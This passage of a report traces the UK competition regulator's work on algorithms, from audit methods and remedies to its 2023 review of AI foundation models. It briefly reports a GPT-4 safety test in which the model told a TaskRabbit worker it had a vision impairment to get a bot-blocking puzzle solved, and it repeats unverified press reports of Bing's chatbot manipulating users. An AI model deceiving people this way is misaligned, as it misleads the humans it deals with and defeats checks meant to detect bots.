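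The next step is to examine the data going into the system and the results coming out. The European Commission did this in the Google Shopping case, where it analysed 1.7 billion search queries. People click on high-ranking results more often, but that could be because those results are better. The Commission therefore simulated swapping the positions of results to see whether the number of clicks changed. If a result loses clicks when it moves down the page, its position matters as well as its quality. This helped the Commission assess how much a demotion could hurt a rival. To establish that Google had exempted its own service, the Commission also needed to know how Google applied its algorithms.

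Investigators can then run the code on test data and see what it does. The CMA considered this more powerful than reading the code, which is extremely difficult for complex software and may not reveal how the program interacts with other systems. But running the code can also miss a problem if the test data differ from the data the system processes in use. Australia's competition authority had experts examine both code and data in its case against the hotel comparison site Trivago, whose rankings gave significant weight to how much booking sites paid it.

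A randomised trial tests the whole system on real users, as Google's trial of blocking cookies did. The firm assigns people at random to different versions, so a difference in outcomes is probably due to the algorithm. The CMA thought this might be the most effective way to audit many systems. Large websites already run such trials routinely, but an investigator needs the firm's cooperation or the legal power to demand it. A trial at one firm also cannot easily show how its rivals would respond, and collusion depends on those responses.

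### Remedies

The CMA said that after a formal investigation it might order a firm to explain its algorithm to consumers, or to give researchers, auditors and regulators more detailed information and let them test the system. It could demand regular compliance reports or continuous access to data, and require the firm to publish risk assessments before changing an algorithm. It could also order changes to the algorithm itself and make the firm appoint a trustee to monitor them.

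If a firm publishes a detailed account of its ranking algorithm, sellers can use it to manipulate the rankings, and competitors that understand each other's pricing algorithms may find it easier to collude. The CMA therefore thought firms should sometimes give full explanations only to auditors and regulators. It also favoured continued monitoring, since a firm may retrain or replace an algorithm soon after an audit. An algorithm may also behave differently with real customers and competitors than it did in a controlled test.

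### What the respondents said

The CMA received 35 responses, including some from Google, Facebook, Uber, banks, lawyers, academics and consumer groups. Most respondents agreed that it had chosen the right harms. Its May 2021 summary mostly attributes views to "some" or "several" respondents without naming them, and does not answer their criticisms.

Several respondents wanted more discussion of the benefits of algorithms. The CMA had discussed benefits including useful recommendations, more efficient pricing and cheaper tools for small businesses, but it had not weighed them against the harms. It would need to do so before intervening in a particular market.

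Many also asked for better evidence of how common and serious each harm was. This was probably the most important criticism, and the CMA had largely conceded it in advance, writing that there was "relatively little empirical work" on some of the harms and almost none that it knew of in the UK. Its examples show only that a harm can happen, so they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

The request for legal analysis was also reasonable, because the CMA had chosen to leave it out. Businesses could not tell from the paper whether a practice might fall under competition law, consumer law or the planned rules for large digital firms. Respondents disagreed about collusion. Some thought existing law was adequate because people program most algorithms, while others thought that algorithms that teach themselves to collude might require a rethink of competition law.

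Uber objected to an example about its prices, saying that it did not set fares using information about individual riders or their devices, such as their payment method or a low battery. This denial contradicts the press speculation about payment methods that the CMA had cited. But the CMA's only claim about batteries was that Uber's head of economic research had said people with low batteries were more likely to accept higher fares, which could be true even if Uber did not use that information. The denial also does not contradict a 2017 report that Uber priced some routes according to what it expected customers to pay, because a route is not information about a particular rider or device.

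Respondents considered mystery shopping too superficial as an audit method and some kinds of data access too detailed to keep up with commercial changes. They also worried about privacy and trade secrets. The CMA had acknowledged many of the practical limits, including that algorithms change and that scraping may not work. It had paid less attention to the objection that firms often do not keep the data they used to train a model, so auditors cannot inspect them. The consumer group Which? argued in its *Which submission to call for information Algorithms competition and consumer harm* that firms should be responsible for their data as well as for what their algorithms do with them.

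Many companies buy ready-made AI systems as a service, and some respondents warned that a bias in one supplier's system could spread to all of its customers. The CMA had barely considered this risk. The respondents also warned that consumers would have less choice if a few companies dominated cloud computing, the rented computing power on which many online services depend. The CMA had mentioned the hundreds of machine learning services on Amazon's cloud marketplace as a sign of how widely businesses were adopting the technology, but it had not treated the suppliers as a possible competition problem.

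### What followed

The CMA did much of the work it had promised, though it is hard to know how much of this was due to the programme. It investigated how Google and Amazon dealt with fake reviews, published its two papers on choice architecture, and worked with three other regulators on a 2022 paper about algorithmic audits.

The CMA took longer to produce the legal guidance that respondents wanted. It published advice on pricing algorithms and competition law in 2024 and more detailed advice on collusion in March 2026. That same month, in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), it told businesses that they are responsible if an AI agent they use does something illegal. In 2021 some respondents had argued that a business using someone else's algorithm should be able to rely on the developer's assurances, and so avoid liability for consequences it did not know about and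 had taken all reasonable steps to prevent.

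## Joint work with other regulators and the 2023 review of foundation models

Some of the CMA's digital work overlaps with that of other regulators. In the Privacy Sandbox case, for example, a change meant to protect privacy could also have harmed Google's competitors. In July 2020 the CMA, the Information Commissioner's Office and the communications regulator Ofcom formed the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) to work together more closely on digital regulation. The Financial Conduct Authority joined in April 2021, according to the DRCF (2022).

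The DRCF has no legal powers of its own, so only the individual regulators can investigate or fine a firm. The four regulators use the forum to share expertise, publish joint research and give businesses consistent messages. When a problem such as financial scams on social media concerns more than one of them, each has to act under its own legislation.

### Shared concerns about algorithms

In 2021 the DRCF began a project on "algorithmic processing", meaning any automated processing of data, from machine learning to simple statistics. The term covers the formula that the exams regulator Ofqual used to decide A-level grades in 2020. Two discussion papers followed on 28 April 2022. The first, the DRCF's *The benefits and harms of algorithms* (2022), opens by warning readers not to treat it as a sign of any member's current or future policy.

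The regulators agreed on their priorities in internal workshops, then grouped the harms and benefits of algorithms into six areas where they might work together. These were transparency, fairness, access to information and services, the resilience of infrastructure, people's autonomy in making decisions, and healthy competition.

Competition was one of the six areas, but the DRCF also thought that transparency and better access would promote it. For example, vendors with better products are more likely to win business if buyers can check what vendors say about their software. The DRCF did not connect autonomy with competition in this way. This is odd, because that same month the CMA's work on choice architecture treated practices that steer people's decisions as a possible threat to competition.

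The DRCF was also concerned that long supply chains make it hard to tell who is accountable when something goes wrong. One company may collect data, another label it and a third use it to train an algorithm. Organisations that buy algorithms often know little about their origins and limitations. The regulators warned that having a person check an algorithm's decisions is not a foolproof safeguard.

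The CMA's contribution is hard to separate from the others' because the regulators presented the paper as a shared view. They listed the CMA's 2021 paper among their earlier work, along with the Information Commissioner's guidance on explaining AI decisions and Ofcom's research on moderating online content. Responses went to an email address at the CMA, so its staff probably helped run the consultation.

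### A market for audits

The second paper was about algorithmic audits, which could range from a check of how an organisation governs its algorithms to a deep technical review. An audit might test whether a firm complies with particular rules, or look more generally for risks it should deal with. In 2021 the CMA had mainly considered how a regulator could examine an algorithm, whereas the DRCF was more interested in private firms that sell audits as a service.

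Some consultancies and technology companies already offered tools for testing algorithms for bias. But there were no common standards, so the quality of audits varied, and the DRCF thought this was holding back the market. Regulators could set standards and accredit auditors themselves, or they could let industry lead and help when needed. The DRCF asked for views on six possible roles for regulators:

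- explaining how outside audits could support regulation
- writing guidance for auditors
- helping to shape auditing standards
- sharing information with auditors
- accrediting auditors
- setting up sandboxes, in which firms can test products under a regulator's supervision

The DRCF received 31 responses, about eight of them from private firms, and published a summary in September 2022. Most respondents supported both papers. They generally liked the ideas of explaining how audits fit into regulation and writing guidance for auditors. A number opposed having auditors share information with regulators, mainly because of security and privacy. Several warned that accreditation could be expensive for regulators and burdensome for auditing firms. Some wanted the depth of an audit to depend on the stakes, since an algorithm that affects exam results across the country needs more scrutiny than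 one that makes a minor decision about one person.

Many respondents worried about algorithms that organisations buy off the shelf. The developer knows how the system works and the buyer knows how it will be used, so neither can identify all the risks alone. Respondents also repeatedly asked what they had to do to comply with the law, much as they had after the CMA's 2021 paper. For the following year, the DRCF planned work on how organisations buy AI systems, such as age verification technology. The four regulators also planned to share what they had learned about auditing.

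### The scope of the foundation model review

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Microsoft and Google soon began adding similar technology to their own products. These products use foundation models, which developers can adapt to many tasks. The CMA announced a review of these models on 4 May 2023 in a short launch document, *AI Foundation Models* (2023).

The review's three themes were competition between foundation model developers, the models' effect on competition in other markets, and consumer protection. The CMA left several subjects to the government and other regulators, including jobs, privacy, copyright and most harmful online content. It also excluded artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task, and wider questions of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

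The CMA still wanted to know whether models could mislead consumers. Its findings described a safety test of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, in which the model asked a worker on the freelance marketplace TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that websites use to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

The CMA's decision not to examine the supply of advanced chips in detail had more effect on the results, because access to computing power became one of its main concerns.

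The CMA spoke to more than 70 organisations and experts, and published its findings on 18 September 2023 in a long report, *AI Foundation Models* (2023). It usually attributed what it had heard to an unnamed "stakeholder", and it had said when it launched the review that it did not intend to publish summaries of the evidence on its website. Readers therefore cannot judge how far a company's commercial interests may have shaped its answers.

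### Data and computing power

Developers first train a foundation model on a very large and varied collection of data, a stage called pre-training. They can then fine-tune it on a much smaller collection to specialise it or improve its behaviour. The CMA found that barriers to entry were much higher for pre-training than for fine-tuning.

In 2023 most pre-training data came from the public web. Meta's LLaMA and OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, had used only freely available sources. But one group of researchers had estimated that developers could run out of high-quality public text within three years, and sites such as Reddit and Stack Overflow were reportedly starting to charge more for their data. Companies that already owned useful data might then have an advantage.

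Search engines might have an advantage even with public data. Websites that want to appear in search results are less likely to block a search engine's crawlers, and the engine's index helps separate useful pages from junk. One stakeholder estimated that cleaning web data to a similar standard would cost tens of millions of dollars. However, developers had already built many strong models without a search index.

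The value of data from users was less clear. In 2020 the CMA had concluded that Google's larger number of queries helped it improve its search results. Two stakeholders doubted that foundation models benefit in the same way, because developers had to check users' reactions for quality and safety before feeding them back into a model. But one company with many users said that additional feedback had not become less valuable so far. The CMA thought the benefit could be large in AI-powered search, where an answer that helps one person will often help others who ask something similar.

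Computing power was a more immediate obstacle. Meta trained one version of LLaMA on 2,048 specialist chips for 21 days, at an estimated cost of $4 million. OpenAI reportedly spent more than $100 million developing GPT-4. Fine-tuning an existing model was far cheaper. Researchers made the chatbot Vicuna by fine-tuning LLaMA for about $300.

The $300 did not include the cost of LLaMA itself, and Meta's original licence allowed only research use. Meta then released Llama 2 for commercial use, but not to companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Small developers could therefore enter the market cheaply, but only while someone else was willing to release a good pre-trained model.

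Developers with enough money could still struggle to get chips, which were in short supply. Most rented them from cloud computing companies. Developers could pay the standard price with no guarantee that chips would be available, or sign a contract for one or three years and perhaps wait six to nine months. A partnership with a cloud company offered lower prices and higher priority, but only a few developers had one. None of the three largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, offered Nvidia's A100 chips in the UK. This was a particular problem for UK developers whose data was too sensitive to store abroad.

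There was also evidence of healthy competition. The French company Mistral raised $113 million four weeks after it was founded, and the CMA listed 160 foundation models from a wide range of organisations. But the list included research projects and models that their developers had replaced. The CMA could not find systematic figures on users or revenue, so it could not tell which models led the market.

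### Companies that supply their competitors

Microsoft had reportedly invested over $10 billion in OpenAI and was its exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft used OpenAI's models in its own products and sold access to those models through its cloud service. Google developed its own models but also invested in Anthropic, a competing developer, and supplied it with computing power. Partnerships like these can give a small developer resources it could not otherwise afford, but can also leave it dependent on a competitor.

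The CMA was concerned that a company with a powerful model might refuse to supply it to businesses that compete with the company's other products, or might give them a worse version. Suppose a developer earns £10 million a year from licensing its model to a rival maker of writing software. Cutting off the rival would be profitable only if the developer's own writing software then earned more than £10 million a year in extra profit.

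The rival must also have no alternative supplier. In 2023 businesses told the CMA that they could switch between models fairly easily, so a developer that refused to supply a rival might only have lost a customer. The CMA described such conduct as hypothetical and did not find that any company had engaged in it.

Switching could become harder for consumers as well. An assistant that has learned someone's writing style is more useful to them than a new one, so they may stay with it even if a competitor offers a better product. The CMA thought letting people take their data with them would help.

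The CMA could not say whether chatbots would weaken or strengthen Google's position in search. Google's share of UK searches has barely changed since, but that figure does not count the questions people now ask chatbots instead.

### False information and misplaced trust

The CMA's main concern for consumers was that foundation models sometimes produce convincing but false information. Dishonest businesses could also use them to write fake reviews and scam emails more cheaply. In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, 26 per cent of people in the UK had used generative AI, and 43 per cent of those users wrongly believed that its answers were always factually correct.

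Warning people about errors may not be enough. OpenAI had suggested that a model can become more dangerous as it becomes more truthful, because people learn to trust it and stop checking. Developers have since replaced the models whose error rates appear in the CMA's report, but this problem could persist as long as models make any mistakes.

It was also unclear who should put things right when a consumer was harmed. A bank might use a chatbot from one company that runs on a model from another, and each could blame the others. The CMA called this the "many hands" problem. In 2022, the DRCF had raised a similar concern about algorithms.

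### The seven principles

The CMA announced seven principles for the market in a press release, the CMA's *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*:

- Accountability: developers and the businesses that use their models are accountable for what consumers receive.
- Access: developers can get the data, computing power and other inputs they need without unnecessary restrictions.
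- Diversity: the market has a lasting variety of business models, both open and closed.
- Choice: businesses have enough options when deciding how to use foundation models.
- Flexibility: businesses can switch between models or use several at once.
- Fair dealing: companies do not engage in anti-competitive conduct, such as harmful self-preferencing or forcing customers to take products together.
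- Transparency: consumers and businesses receive information about the risks and limitations of what the models produce.

The principles were proposals and did not create new legal duties. The CMA said they would guide its approach to AI, including its use of the new powers over digital markets that Parliament was then considering.

### How much the review owed to the earlier work

At launch, the CMA presented the review as part of its response to recent government work on AI, especially the March 2023 White Paper, which asked regulators to apply five principles to AI. It also cited a report by Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and the priorities in its own draft annual plan. It mentioned the DRCF only as a way of working with other regulators, and did not mention the 2021 paper or the DaTA unit.

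The review had some direct links to the CMA's earlier work. CMA staff had started to scan for important new technologies and made foundation models a priority in 2022. In its September findings, the CMA drew on its studies of digital advertising and mobile phones to explain how a few companies can come to dominate a digital market. It cited its choice architecture research as evidence that default settings influence people. When it considered advertising in chatbots, it also referred to its advice for hotel booking sites, since consumers need to know whether a payment has affected the answer they receive. But the chapters on competition and consumer protection did not cite the 2021 paper.

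Neither the launch document nor the press release named the staff who carried out the review. The DaTA unit had worked on almost all of the CMA's digital cases, so it probably took part.

Several concerns from 2021 returned in a new form. Self-preferencing had mainly meant platforms ranking their own services above others, and by 2023 it also included developers that might withhold a model from competitors. The CMA had wanted firms to explain how their algorithms worked, and now it also wanted people to know when they were reading AI output and how reliable it was. Accountability became more prominent as more companies had a part in each product. The concern about fake reviews had been how well platforms used algorithms to remove them, but now AI could also write them.

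The CMA's findings on competition and consumers in the 2023 review did not cover algorithmic collusion or personalised pricing, which had been central to its work since 2018. The CMA also treated biased and discriminatory outputs as outside the scope of the review, although discrimination had been one of its main concerns in 2021.

The concerns about computing power and partnerships were largely new. In 2023 the CMA also examined who could afford to build the technology, after focusing in 2021 mostly on how firms used their algorithms. Respondents to the 2021 paper had warned about the power of cloud companies, but the CMA did not pursue the point at the time.

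The review also made little use of the audit methods the CMA had set out in 2021. To compare the models' performance, the CMA collected scores that developers and others had already published, but many scores were missing. It repeated press reports that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had tried to manipulate users, but said it had not verified them. This was reasonable for a broad review completed in less than five months, but it meant the CMA did not test whether its audit methods would work on foundation models.

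### After the review

The CMA promised to report in early 2024 on how businesses had received and adopted the principles. It published this update, *AI Foundation Models* (2024), on 11 April.

By 2026 the CMA was giving businesses more specific advice about AI agents, which can carry out tasks for them such as dealing with customers. Its position was that a business is responsible if its agent breaks consumer law, which partly resolves the question of accountability it had left open in 2023. A customer can hold the business responsible without first working out which supplier caused the problem, although the business and its suppliers may still disagree about who should pay.
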